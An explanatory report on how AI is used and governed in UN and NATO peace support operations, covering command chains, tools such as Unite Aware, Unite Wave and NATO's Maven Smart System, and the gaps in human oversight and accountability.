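# Governance of Artificial Intelligence in UN and NATO Peace Support Operations: Accountability Gaps and the Place of Humans

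## What are peace support operations, and who decides what in them?

A peace support operation is a mission that an international organisation or a group of states sends to prevent, end or contain an armed conflict. NATO and the African Union use this term, while the United Nations (UN) speaks of peacekeeping and, more broadly, peace operations. Most of the personnel are soldiers, but police officers and civilians also serve. They patrol, monitor ceasefires, talk to local leaders and protect civilians. The UN and NATO are both starting to use artificial intelligence (AI) in these operations, chiefly to gather and analyse information and to help people make decisions. Who is accountable for the results depends first on who commands whom. Command in peace operations is unusually divided because an international organisation directs troops who belong to many states, usually on the territory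 of another state.

### Kinds of operation and their size

The Security Council, the fifteen-member UN body responsible for international peace and security, has authorised peacekeeping missions since 1948. According to UN News' *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (2026), peacekeepers help the parties to a conflict reach a political solution and try to reduce armed violence in the meantime. Special political missions do diplomatic work without large military forces. Their civilian staff mediate, support political transitions and deal with governments, conflict parties and civil society.

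Peace enforcement rests on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council authorise military force, and it does not always require the consent of the parties. UN peacekeepers, the "Blue Helmets", do not take part in it directly. The Council leaves such operations to others, including the African Union.

At the end of 2025 the UN had 53,007 international personnel in its operations, according to *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*, a fact sheet of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn, 2026). Eleven peacekeeping missions accounted for 50,987 of them, and nearly three quarters of the peacekeepers served in the Central African Republic, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Seven special political missions had about 2,000 in total. The UN's own count of political missions, which includes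 much smaller offices, some with a staff of two, was about 40 in 2024.

The numbers have since fallen. The mission in Western Sahara closed on 31 October 2026 after the Council failed to agree to renew its mandate, leaving ten peacekeeping missions. The force of about 7,500 in Lebanon is due to end operations at the end of December, according to UN News' *UN peacekeeping chief warns of ‘security vacuum’ as Blue Helmets leave Lebanon* (2026). Of the seven political missions, the one in Iraq closed at the end of 2025 and the one in Somalia in October 2026, UN News reported.

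Much of the earlier decline came from a shortage of cash, which Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn trace to member states that paid their dues late or not at all. In 2025 the UN cut spending on its operations by 15 per cent and uniformed personnel by around a quarter. In a review he presented in August 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended lighter, more mobile missions with stronger data and threat analysis. Software probably appeals partly because there are fewer people to send.

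NATO's main current peace support operation is the Kosovo Force (KFOR), which entered Kosovo in June 1999 after NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia. KFOR takes its mandate from Security Council Resolution 1244 and from an agreement between NATO, Yugoslavia and Serbia. NATO (2025) describes it as a peace-support operation and, because it acts under Chapter VII, also as peace enforcement. Its troops respond third to security incidents, after the Kosovo Police and the European Union's rule-of-law mission. Some serve in liaison and monitoring teams that keep in touch with municipalities and ethnic groups.

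NATO's *KFOR Placemat* (2026) lists 4,636 KFOR troops from 33 countries in February 2026, including 907 from Italy and 590 from the United States. In June, NATO announced that it would reduce the force gradually and could reverse the cuts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO to cut Kosovo peacekeeper numbers* (2026).

### Three principles, and why they matter for AI

UN peacekeepers work under three principles. The main parties to the conflict must consent to the mission, the mission must be impartial between them, and peacekeepers may use force only in self-defence or in defence of the mandate. In the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026), member states called respect for these principles essential to the success of peacekeeping.

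The principles affect both what a mission can use AI for and which of its errors do the most damage. An army at war collects information about its enemy without asking permission, and much of the argument about military AI concerns software that helps to choose targets. A peacekeeping mission normally has no enemy in that sense, and it stays in the country by consent. The United Nations says that an operation without consent risks becoming a party to the conflict and sliding towards enforcement. Software that gathers images, messages or radio traffic from the host state (the state where the mission works) can endanger consent even when its output is accurate, if the government or an armed group takes the collection for espionage.

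The UN training material *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2026) describes impartiality as even-handed and unbiased contact with all parties. A program that learns from incident reports can undermine this without anyone intending it. Patrols and informants reach some communities more often than others, so the mission records more violence in those communities. If planners then send patrols where the program predicts violence, the patrols produce still more records from the same places. If the mission's warnings keep pointing to one community, people there will see the mission as partisan and may stop talking to it.

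Because of the limit on force, a UN analyst usually has to work out where to send a patrol or whom to warn, and hardly ever what to strike. The worst error is therefore often a failure to act. For example, the software rates a village as safe, the patrol goes elsewhere, and no peacekeepers are there when attackers come. This is harder to investigate than a wrongful strike, because no soldier fired and no order names the village.

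This contrast with war has limits. Defence of the mandate can include force to protect civilians, so peacekeepers may still shoot in response to a computer's warning. KFOR is an enforcement operation, which gives it a firmer legal basis for acting without consent than a UN peacekeeping mission has. Even so, NATO speaks of fulfilling the UN mandate impartially, and KFOR could hardly do its work if Kosovo's Serbs or Albanians came to see its surveillance as hostile.

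### From the Security Council to the patrol

The Security Council establishes a UN mission and sets its mandate, which defines the mission's tasks and powers. The General Assembly approves its funding. The Secretary-General carries out the mandate and delegates authority to a head of mission, who is usually a civilian in large missions. The Under-Secretary-General for Peace Operations, a senior official in the Secretariat (the UN's permanent staff), ranks between them and gives political and strategic direction. These rules come from the United Nations (2019) policy on authority, command and control. The policy's review date passed in October 2021, but it was still the reference for trainers in the United Nations' *How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (2026).

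Inside the mission, the force commander reports to the head of mission and holds "UN operational command and control" over all military units. The force commander places those units under subordinate commanders, such as sector heads, who assign their tasks. Officials in the UN chain who pass delegated authority down remain accountable for the decisions others make under it.

Information technology falls under the Under-Secretary-General for Operational Support, so the officials who supply a software system are not the ones who direct the operation that uses it. In the field, the chief of staff, rather than the force commander, oversees the joint analysis centre, the operations centre and the body that coordinates peacekeeping-intelligence. Peacekeeping-intelligence is the UN's term for information that missions collect and analyse for their own safety and to protect civilians. A computer-generated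 warning may therefore begin in an office under the chief of staff and lead to a patrol under the force commander.

The UN and NATO both divide decisions into three levels. Political bodies and headquarters take strategic decisions, the mission or force headquarters takes operational ones, and units in the field take tactical ones. In UN missions the levels overlap, because the head of mission decides on both strategy and operations. The UN deliberately leaves more decisions to the field. Its policy contrasts this with organisations that keep all strategic and even operational responsibility in headquarters outside the mission area.

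KFOR has more of its upper command outside Kosovo. The North Atlantic Council, where every NATO member has a seat and decisions require consensus, decides all adjustments to KFOR's posture. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads NATO's strategic command for operations, is next in the chain, followed by Joint Force Command Naples. KFOR's commander in Pristina reports to Naples. *New NATO leadership in Kosovo signals evolving security priorities* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Major General Roberto Vergori of Italy has been KFOR's commander since 14 October 2026. Two regional commands, East and West, direct the troops on the ground.

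A troop reduction in 2010 shows how a decision moves through this chain. NATO's military authorities recommended cutting the force from about 10,200 troops to about 5,000, the Council authorised the cut that October, and NATO declared it in effect the following February.

The table compares the two chains. Its last column gives examples of choices about an AI tool that would naturally be made at each level.

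| Level | UN peacekeeping mission | KFOR | Example of a choice about an AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Security Council, Secretary-General, Department of Peace Operations, head of mission | North Atlantic Council, Supreme Allied Commander Europe | Whether to permit the tool, and under which rules |
| Operational | Mission headquarters, force commander, sector headquarters | Joint Force Command Naples, KFOR headquarters | Which areas and data it covers, and what score triggers an alert |
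| Tactical | Battalions, companies, patrols | Regional commands and their units | Whether to act on an alert |

### What contributing states keep

The UN has no army of its own, and most soldiers in a NATO operation also belong to national forces. States lend their soldiers with conditions. The *Military Manual* of the United Nations (2024) lists the contributing country's criminal law and military justice codes among the rules that apply to its peacekeepers. If a soldier commits a crime, the soldier's own state prosecutes. In its 2026 report, the United Nations' Special Committee emphasised that contributing states must investigate allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse robustly and promptly, and called on them to report the outcome. It also noted that the UN can impose a sanction by suspending payments for the individual contingent members concerned.

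States also keep some control over operations. Italy's Chief of the Defence Staff retains operational command of the Italian troops in KFOR and exercises it through a national headquarters, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The US withdrawal*. Governments can attach caveats, which are national limits on what their soldiers may do, and commanders do not always learn of them in advance. Challenges Forum's *Mission Leadership, Coordination and Integration* gives the example of the joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur, where undeclared caveats emerged during a crisis and mission leaders had to negotiate over them while civilians needed protection.

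Instructions from mission headquarters may therefore not determine how a contingent uses AI tools. A government could forbid its soldiers to rely on the mission's software, or equip them with its own drones and software. Split command also complicates attribution, the legal determination of whether an act counts as the organisation's or the state's.

### What the software does

The term "AI" covers programs that work and fail in different ways. One kind, the predictive model, estimates how likely an event is. Its developers collect past records, such as attacks, food prices and troop movements in each district, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its estimates fit what happened. It can then estimate the probability of the event in each district for the coming month.

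Such forecasts are harder to use than their accuracy suggests because attacks are rare. Suppose attackers strike 10 of 200 districts in a month, and a model correctly flags 8 of them but also wrongly flags one in ten of the 190 quiet districts. The duty officer receives 27 alerts, of which 19 are false, and gets no alert for two of the districts that are attacked.

An image classifier sorts pictures, or parts of pictures, into categories its developers chose beforehand, such as burnt and intact roofs. It learns from examples people have labelled, then gives each new picture a score for each category. Somebody must decide how high a score counts as a match. A lower threshold misses fewer cases but produces more false alarms. A classifier that learned from dry-season photographs may also do worse once the rains change how the ground looks.

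A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. It can translate a leaflet, summarise a week of patrol reports or answer an analyst's question, but it can also write fluent, false sentences whose wording does not reveal the error. Language models tend to be weaker in languages with little written material, which is a handicap in many of the places where peacekeepers work.

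A decision-support system is defined by its role, which is to rank, predict or recommend while a person formally decides. It may use any of the programs above, or only fixed rules and a map. The person may have little real influence on the decision, because an officer with two minutes and no access to the underlying reports will usually do what the system recommends.

### Three tests for keeping humans at the centre

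Calls to keep humans at the centre of AI do not specify which humans, or what those humans should be able to do. At least three groups have a stake in a peace operation: the staff and soldiers who use an AI system, the commanders and officials responsible for it, and the people who live where the operation works. Each group needs something different, so there is a separate test for each, and a system can pass one and fail the others.

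The override test is whether the user can judge the output and reject it. Having a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves, is not enough to pass. The person also needs sufficient information, time and authority to change the outcome, which is what meaningful human control requires. Even then, the person may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the case of the village that the software rated as safe, the duty officer passes the test only if she can see what the rating is based on, has time to compare it with what local contacts report, and has the authority to send the patrol anyway without having to justify the decision to three superiors.

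Under the answerability test, a named person must explain the decision and face a sanction if it was wrong. The UN rule that officials remain accountable for authority they delegate assumes that one person delegates to another. With software, a decision can be split among the official who bought it, another who set the alert threshold, an analyst who forwarded the rating and a commander who moved the patrol. Each can truthfully say that their part was small and reasonable. Unless somebody has settled in advance who answers for the whole decision, an inquiry may find that many people contributed to it but no one was responsible.

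The remedy test requires that the villagers have usable rights to learn that software played a part, to have false information about them corrected, to complain to someone who must reply, and to receive compensation for harm. They had no say in the mandate or the choice of software, and the legal immunities of international organisations often prevent them from suing in national courts. A careful duty officer and a commander who accepts the blame would satisfy the other two tests but still leave the villagers without a remedy.

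A harm falls into an accountability gap when no person or body can in practice be made to explain it, bear a sanction or provide a remedy. A complaints office that no villager can reach does not close the gap. The same questions arise in Kosovo, though the offices are different. If a classifier wrongly marks a family's car as one that smugglers use, and soldiers stop it week after week, the soldier at the checkpoint must be able to disregard the match, someone in Pristina, Naples or the soldier's own capital must answer for the harm, and the family must have a way to get the entry removed.

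## What do peace operations use AI for?

How much the override, answerability and remedy tests matter today depends on what the software in peace operations already does. In UN missions, it mostly stores, maps and shares reports that people have written. The best-documented use of AI is transcribing and translating local radio broadcasts. NATO has bought a much more powerful product, the Maven Smart System, for the headquarters above KFOR in the chain of command, but there is no public sign yet that KFOR uses it.

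Writers often call any drone or database "AI", and they do not always separate tools in use from plans. The table therefore gives a status for each use. "In service" means staff work with the tool, "pilot" means a mission has tried it, and "proposal" covers requests, studies and suggestions. The last column shows whether descriptions of the tool mention AI or a function that requires it.

| Level | Use | Status | AI? |
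|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Recording and charting mission performance | In service | None described |
| Strategic | Forecasts of violence | Available from outside researchers; little sign of use in peacekeeping | Yes |
| Strategic | Automated analysis of opinion surveys | Proposal | Yes |
| Operational | Unite Aware (incidents, patrols, maps) | In service in Cyprus, the Central African Republic and South Sudan | None described |
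| Operational | Radio transcription and translation | In service in three missions | Yes |
| Operational | Maps of flood displacement in South Sudan | Pilot | Yes |
| Operational | Cargo drones | In service; medical deliveries are a proposal | None described |
| Operational | Maven Smart System at NATO headquarters | In service; no sign of use in KFOR | Yes |
| Tactical | Observation by camera and drone | In service | None described |
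| Tactical | Detection of hostile drones | Equipment on offer to UN missions | Depends on the equipment |
| Tactical | AI for the safety of bases and personnel | Proposal | Yes |
| Tactical | Live machine translation on patrol | Proposal | Yes |

### Forecasts and analysis at headquarters

Conflict forecasts can give headquarters weeks or months to move troops or send a mediator. VIEWS, a well-known system developed by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, estimates monthly deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, both for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres wide. Planners could use its forecasts to decide which province needs a reserve battalion, but they are too coarse for deciding which village a patrol should visit. There is little public evidence that UN missions use VIEWS in their planning.

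The UN's political department set up an innovation cell in 2020. According to Challenges Forum's *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025), the cell has produced a platform that uses open satellite data to track water scarcity in regions such as West and Central Africa. Scarce water can push herders and farmers into the same places, so analysts can use the maps to decide where to look more closely, though the maps do not predict attacks.

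UNSSC, the UN's staff college, wrote in an article about a 2026 panel of practitioners that the question was no longer whether to use AI in conflict prevention but how. Member states sounded less certain in March 2026, when the UN Special Committee asked the Secretariat to explore the "potential use" of AI for the safety of personnel and to report on its risks and opportunities. The two positions are compatible, because an analyst testing a program in New York takes fewer risks than a base commander relying on one.

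Peacekeeping operations are probably adopting language models mainly as office tools. The UN launched an AI literacy programme for peacekeeping staff, according to the Secretary-General's 2025 report, *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations*. The UN's *Strategy for the Digital Transformation of UN Peacekeeping* mentions generative AI (models that produce text or images) only among the training and resources that help staff with daily tasks.

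An analyst who uses a language model to condense forty patrol reports into one page saves an afternoon. But if only two reports mention a complaint from a small community, the summary may omit it, and the head of mission will not know to ask about it. Challenges Forum warns that missions that rely too much on generative AI may interpret events less well and unintentionally reinforce existing power inequalities.

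Missions still use ordinary surveys to learn what the public thinks. One survey in South Sudan found that the share of people listening to the mission's Radio Miraya rose from 57 per cent in 2024 to 85 per cent in 2025. The Secretariat has run an innovation programme on three problems, one of which was that planners used perception surveys too little when preparing to protect civilians. Challenges Forum suggests that AI could give missions a more detailed picture of local perceptions, but this remains a proposal.

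Every mission also records its performance in a common planning and assessment system. The United Nations reported in 2025 that staff had used data from the system to produce 28 fact sheets for briefings to the Security Council and other high-level meetings. Software therefore already affects what the Council sees, although the UN does not describe this system as AI.

### Unite Aware and the incident database

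The UN's main operational tool is Unite Aware, a platform on which mission staff record incidents, plan patrols and view both on a map. The UN launched it in February 2017 and tested it in the Central African Republic in 2018 and 2019. It combined previously separate systems for patrol planning, incident reports, asset tracking and maps. Its database of incidents and events is called SAGE (Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise).

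Missions use the platform for different things. In Cyprus, staff use it daily, and it takes in data from closed-circuit cameras in the buffer zone between the two sides, according to a UN project summary. Peacekeepers in the Central African Republic plan and track patrols with it. The mission in South Sudan, the third to receive it, uses it mainly to plan patrols and to get national authorities' approval for them.

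The UN planned to extend Unite Aware to its missions in Kosovo (a civilian mission separate from KFOR), Abyei and Western Sahara by the end of 2025. The UN's *Enhancing Situational Awareness in UN Peacekeeping (Phase 2)* lists four more missions for 2026, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, on the Golan Heights, in the wider Middle East and between India and Pakistan.

Progress has lagged behind such plans before. A 2021 UN article, published by Scoop as *UN launches strategy for digital transformation of peacekeeping*, described a rollout across four missions as already under way. Four years later, the Secretary-General counted South Sudan as the third. The platform's purpose has also become more modest. Computer Weekly wrote in 2021 that it would use modern surveillance technology to find and assess threats to peacekeepers in real time, but the UN now reports using it mostly for record-keeping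 and patrol management.

One explanation for the uneven results, according to the International Peace Institute (2023), is that the Department of Peace Operations too often introduced tools before working out how they could help protect civilians, so mission staff improvised.

The UN writes of advanced data analytics, automated workflows and dashboards, but it is doubtful whether any of these is AI. A program can provide all of them with fixed rules, for example by counting roadblocks each week and sending an email when the count passes five. The UN describes no model that predicts attacks or ranks villages by risk. As described, Unite Aware is a shared database with maps, to which the UN could add a predictive model later.

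### From a patrol's report to the next patrol

Even without AI, software affects which reports people see. In an invented example based on the functions the UN describes, a patrol in the Central African Republic hears from traders that armed men stopped two lorries on the road to a market and beat a driver.

1. The patrol leader, or a duty officer at the base, enters the incident in SAGE with its place, its time and a description. (The UN has piloted mobile tools for collecting patrol data.) The form has fields for some facts and not for others. If there is no field for how the traders recognised the men, that detail may survive only in the patrol leader's notebook.
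2. Someone codes the incident, which means choosing a category such as robbery, illegal roadblock or attack on civilians. A colleague who later searches for attacks on civilians will miss it if it is under robbery. Challenges Forum counts inconsistent data entry among the persistent weaknesses of mission data. If two sectors code the same kind of event differently, one of them will look more violent than it is.
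3. Analysts combine the report with other data, such as earlier incidents, patrol routes and radio broadcasts. If a local station also mentioned the beating, a person or a program must recognise that both accounts concern the same event, or the mission will count it twice.
4. The incident appears on a map or dashboard. Somebody has chosen the dates, categories and area that the screen shows by default, and an officer in a hurry may never change them. A risk ranking would steer her attention further, because it would put some roads at the top of the first page and others on the fourth.
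5. Analysts and operations staff discuss what to do, and a commander assigns a patrol. A planner enters its route in the platform. In South Sudan the approval process with the national authorities comes next, so the host state's officials are part of the path too. The new patrol then sends in its own report.

Software therefore determines what people see mainly when it filters or ranks incidents for display, and also when it merges reports that it treats as duplicates. The officer can reject a ranking that looks wrong to her, but she can't question an incident that the default settings kept off her screen, so the override test can fail. An inquiry would also struggle to find out who was responsible, because whoever limited the map to the last thirty days probably never thought of it as a decision about the road to the market.

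### Radio monitoring, and a doubtful claim about the Congo

Unite Wave is the strongest candidate for an AI tool already in use in UN missions. It collects radio broadcasts in several languages, transcribes and translates them, and helps staff analyse the results. Challenges Forum reports that it supports the missions in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Lebanon, though the Lebanon mission is about to end.

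Two radio stations linked to peacekeeping reach millions of listeners in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the United Nations' *8th A4P+ Progress Report* (2026). If a press officer learns within hours that a station has accused peacekeepers of arming rebels, she can reply before a crowd gathers at the mission's gate.

A transcription error can make criticism look like a threat. If the speech model transcribes a word incorrectly, the translation model will translate the wrong word, and the analyst will see no sign of the error. An analyst who speaks the language can check the recording, but one who doesn't has to trust the text or ask a colleague who does.

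The UN is also developing a platform to analyse information manipulation. In South Sudan, a pilot project has mapped where floods displaced people and where violence followed.

Writers often cite MONUSCO, the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as the example of AI in peacekeeping. UN sources do not support the claim in Tuvdendarjaa's *Artificial Intelligence in Contemporary Peacekeeping Operations* that SAGE, as used there, is an AI tool that combines geospatial data, social media and field sensors to identify potential conflict zones. The UN Innovation Network's *UNDC Digital Transformation Expo Peacekeeping* describes SAGE as a database of incidents and events. The UN scheduled Unite Aware, the platform that includes SAGE, for introduction in MONUSCO only in 2026. MONUSCO may well have used SAGE on its own before then, but it would still have been a database.

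Tuvdendarjaa also cites UN police using a drone to survey up to 12 hectares in 15 minutes, in places they could not otherwise reach and where attackers had allegedly killed members of the Hema community. This required only a camera and a pilot, not AI. Tuvdendarjaa acknowledges in the same paper that no public information confirms the use of AI in many UN missions. MONUSCO does appear to use an AI tool, Unite Wave, but to monitor the radio rather than to predict attacks.

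### Evidence of accuracy and benefit

In its summary of the 2024–2025 rollout project, which had a budget of $876,376, the United Nations says Unite Aware significantly improved situational awareness in three missions. The summary includes no measurement of the improvement or comparison with how staff worked before. The published descriptions of Unite Wave contain no error rates for any language.

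Some figures measure only activity, though they can look like results. The United Nations reported in October 2025 that MONUSCO had responded to 832 early-warning alerts in North Kivu and Ituri provinces. To judge the warnings, readers would also need to know how many were false, how many attacks came without one, and how often peacekeepers arrived in time. The UN does not give those numbers alongside the total, and it does not say that software produced the alerts.

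One of the few before-and-after comparisons is of work done by people. In Am Dafok, in the Central African Republic, the mission's community liaison assistants helped revive local dialogue and a community-based warning network. Incidents connected with the seasonal movement of herds fell by half from 2023 to 2024, and 60 per cent of displaced people were able to return. Without a similar area to compare, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the assistants. Still, the UN's accounts of Unite Aware include no comparable figure. The UN could better measure a tool's effect by introducing it in some sectors before others and comparing missed attacks, response times and harm to civilians.

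### Cameras, drones and translation in the field

Peacekeepers have used long-range cameras, drones and ground surveillance radar for years. AI could help monitor the footage, since no soldier can concentrate on a dozen screens all night. For example, an image classifier could raise an alert when a shape resembles a person or a vehicle.

The UN confirms that it has the cameras and drones, but its account of the cameras in Cyprus does not mention automatic detection. In a single report, the Special Committee praised cameras and monitoring systems for base security but treated AI for the safety of personnel as something to explore.

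Some missions now have less data to analyse. According to the United Nations, MONUSCO and the mission in Lebanon have struggled with the loss of traditional surveillance equipment while small drones have spread quickly around them. On 13 December 2025, a drone attack on a UN logistics base in Kadugli, Sudan, killed six Bangladeshi peacekeepers and seriously injured nine others.

Systems that detect hostile drones usually combine radar, radio receivers and cameras, with software that must distinguish drones from birds and harmless aircraft. The United Nations issued guidelines on counter-drone defences in June 2025, and one of its technical units offered missions three systems under contract. The Secretary-General's report does not specify how these systems work or which missions adopted them. After the Kadugli attack, the Special Committee encouraged the Secretariat to start work on a broader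 framework.

NATO launched a marketplace in November 2026 to speed up purchases of counter-drone technology (NATO, 2026). It may eventually help KFOR, though NATO did not set it up specifically for peace operations.

The UN also flies cargo drones and is studying whether drones could carry medical supplies, which would require clearance from host states. These drones may follow a set route on their own, but that does not make them AI in the sense of a program that learns from data.

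The United Nations Special Committee encourages missions to provide language assistants for conversations on patrol and, where necessary, "technical means of simultaneous translation". A translation program could help a patrol whose only interpreter is ill or belongs to one side of a local dispute. But it could also mistranslate "they passed the village" as "they attacked the village" without anyone present noticing.

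### Target selection and NATO's Maven Smart System

There is no public evidence that any UN mission uses AI to select targets. Tuvdendarjaa describes AI's role in peacekeeping as restricted to non-lethal support, such as data analysis and logistics. This is less certain for the equipment that contingents bring with them, because UN progress reports do not list its software. Counter-drone defence probably comes closest to target selection. A soldier has seconds to react, so if a program labels an object as a hostile drone, that label may in effect determine what the soldier jams or shoots at.

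Challenges Forum is concerned that companies may offer missions AI tools for better "targeting" of their civilian protection work, when others may have used the same tools to commit atrocities elsewhere. Even if a mission used such a tool only to choose patrol routes, the host population might care more about the tool's history than about how the mission used it.

NATO's communications agency, NCIA, bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which the Supreme Allied Commander Europe leads. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the product uses language models and other machine learning to support targeting and planning, combine intelligence, and speed up decisions. NCIA says the purchase was among the fastest in NATO's history, taking six months from the outline of requirements.

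Much of Maven's value comes from combining data that used to be stored separately. An official told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that the American version has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used for analysing data. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* compares Maven to a smartphone, to which users can add apps from many sources. An officer can thus see troop positions, intelligence reports and supply data on one screen instead of asking three offices for them.

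It is harder to establish how much NATO relies on Maven. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO exercises, described Maven in August 2025 as deployed across Allied Command Operations. But in March 2026, Janes reported that NATO had installed it at the supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands, and quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

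By the end of November it had reached initial operating capability, the first formal stage of readiness, and was available to everyone in Allied Command Operations, according to Forces News. Colonel Arnel David, who led the rollout, said that many of his peers would still rather use PowerPoint.

KFOR's superiors in Belgium and Naples therefore probably have access to Maven, and its staff in Pristina may too. But neither NCIA's announcement nor the Forces News article mentions KFOR.

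Maven could technically serve a peace operation. *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that NATO's operational headquarters acquired it for military planning. Planners in Kosovo also need to know where their troops are and which roads are blocked. The US Army's public affairs staff for Africa have experimented with using Maven to follow public information, according to *SETAF-AF public affairs experiment with emerging technology to shape the information environment* (Chase, 2025). This use resembles the UN's monitoring of disinformation and does not involve choosing targets.

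The obstacles are mostly political. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped American forces hit over 1,000 targets on the opening day of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could have hit before they had it. The figure measures speed, not how many of the targets were correct. People in Kosovo who know this may not believe that the same product only helps KFOR plan patrols.

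KFOR's 33 contributing countries also include some that are not in NATO. Their soldiers would need separate permission to use a NATO system or would have to work without it. KFOR's liaison teams depend on local people speaking frankly to them. Before the teams' reports went into Maven, NATO would have to decide whether analysts who work on targeting elsewhere in Allied Command Operations could read what a mayor had told a liaison officer in confidence.

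## How does the UN govern AI in its missions?

The UN's most detailed rule on AI in peacekeeping concerns pictures, video and sound. The UN Department of Peace Operations' procedure, *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026), requires an information officer to get the head of mission's permission before putting an AI-generated drawing of displaced people on a leaflet. The procedure does not apply to AI that analyses data, so an analyst in the same mission could use a program that rates villages by risk without that permission, although a wrong rating could do far more harm than a drawing.

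Most of the UN's other texts either encourage missions to use technology or set out general principles. Peacekeeping staff must follow policies and standard operating procedures, while guidelines mostly give advice. The table lists the main texts, from headquarters down to the field.

| Text | Issued by | Who must follow it | What it requires of people | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on technology in peacekeeping (2021) | Security Council | Nobody | Nothing specific | Nobody |
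| Digital transformation strategy (2021) | Secretary-General | Secretariat and missions, as a plan | Wider use of technology | Member states, by asking for progress reports |
| Principles for the ethical use of AI (2022) | Heads of UN organisations | UN organisations | Human oversight, with the power to override | Each organisation |
| Special Committee's report (March 2026) | Member states | Secretariat, as a political request | A report on AI for the safety of personnel | Member states, at later sessions |
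| Review of peace operations (2026) | Secretary-General | Nobody, until states or the Secretariat act on it | Depends on the follow-up | Depends on the follow-up |
| Peacekeeping-intelligence policy (2019 version) | Peace operations department | Mission staff who handle intelligence | No clandestine collection | Mission leadership |
| Information integrity policy (2024) | Peace operations department | All peacekeeping personnel | No improper concealment; avoidance of harm | Mission leadership |
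| Procedure on AI-generated audiovisual content (2026) | Peace operations department | All peacekeeping personnel and outside suppliers | Permission, human review and labels | Managers, through correction or training |

### Encouragement to use technology, 2014 to 2021

In June 2014 the heads of the UN's peacekeeping and field support departments asked five experts how technology could make missions more effective. Their report, *Performance Peacekeeping* (United Nations, 2015), described missions so far behind other forces that some countries with very capable armies and police were reluctant to join the harder operations. Its non-binding recommendations were to choose widely available equipment over proprietary systems and to be highly transparent about how missions adopt and use it.

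The panel also addressed some governments' suspicion, which still shapes the debate, that "technology" and "innovation" were polite words for intrusive surveillance. The experts replied that peacekeepers do not lose their impartiality by knowing more about their surroundings, and that missions should have access to information that anyone can obtain. This is convincing for satellite images on open sale, but less so for software that combines thousands of individually harmless items into a map of where a government's troops sleep, since nobody could have looked that up.

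The panel promised that technology would not replace the human presence in missions, but it also proposed a "Special Technical Mission", through which the Security Council could use commercial satellites, sensors and other data sources with or without peacekeepers. A mission made up of sensors alone would leave the people it monitored with no patrol to complain to, but it may look more attractive than it did in 2015 now that the UN has cut its uniformed personnel by around a quarter.

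In a 2021 statement, the Security Council recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a republished UN News report. Such a statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members but does not oblige missions to do anything.

Guterres launched the digital transformation strategy in the same year. He wanted more innovation at headquarters and in the field, and wanted missions to detect and analyse threats to civilians and peacekeepers sooner. Scoop quoted him as saying that this required "a shift in peacekeeping culture". Responsible use was also among the strategy's goals, but a sector commander cannot learn from that goal who has to check a forecast before a patrol leaves.

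### Ethical principles, but apparently no Secretariat-wide rule

In 2022, the UN System Chief Executives Board, in which the heads of UN organisations meet under the Secretary-General, endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI. The principles require that people be able to oversee an AI system, decide when to use it and override its decisions. As a rule, organisations must not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. The principles come closer to the override test than any other general UN text.

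A mission can easily comply with the rule on life-and-death decisions. If software rates a village as safe and a commander sends the patrol elsewhere, a person has made the decision, so the mission complies even if the commander had no time to question the rating. The board also cannot discipline a peacekeeper or compensate a villager, and each organisation is responsible for applying the principles to itself.

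The Secretary-General's bulletins set binding rules for staff of the UN Secretariat. The UN Department of Peace Operations drew on all the bulletins on data and technology for its 2026 procedure, which lists four. They cover the use of computers (2004), record-keeping (2007), the classification of information (2007) and the protection of personal data (2024). None has AI in its title, so there was probably no bulletin on AI by June 2026. The Secretariat may regulate AI in less formal documents.

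The UN approves individual AI products. Staff may use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with information classified up to and including "Confidential". They may not put private or sensitive data into outside translation tools that the organisation has not cleared. Clearance reduces the risk of leaks, but it does not establish whether Copilot's output, such as a summary of forty patrol reports, is accurate.

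The department also cites human rights guidance on digital technology that the Secretary-General issued in 2024. The UN's communications department is preparing guidelines on the ethical use of AI. These would complement the peacekeeping procedure but would not extend it to analysis.

### What member states asked for in March 2026

The Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations is the General Assembly's forum for peacekeeping policy. Its members include the states that supply most of the troops. This year they negotiated their recommendations from 20 February to 13 March, and the report containing them went to the General Assembly. The recommendations are political requests, and the Secretariat, rather than individual soldiers, has to respond to them.

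In paragraph 112, the Committee asked the Secretariat to explore the potential use of AI in improving the safety and security of personnel, "including its risks and opportunities", and to report to member states. The request does not cover AI for protecting civilians, which is the purpose people most often give for early-warning software. It also has no deadline, though in the same paragraph the Committee asked for an update on the digital strategy before its next session. The request neither permits nor forbids any tool, because it is a request for information.

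The update on the strategy could be more useful. Members want to know how the strategy has improved safety, field support, and data collection and analysis, and what plans there are to extend Unite Aware, the platform for incidents and patrols. A serious answer would need the measurements that are missing from the UN's own account of Unite Aware.

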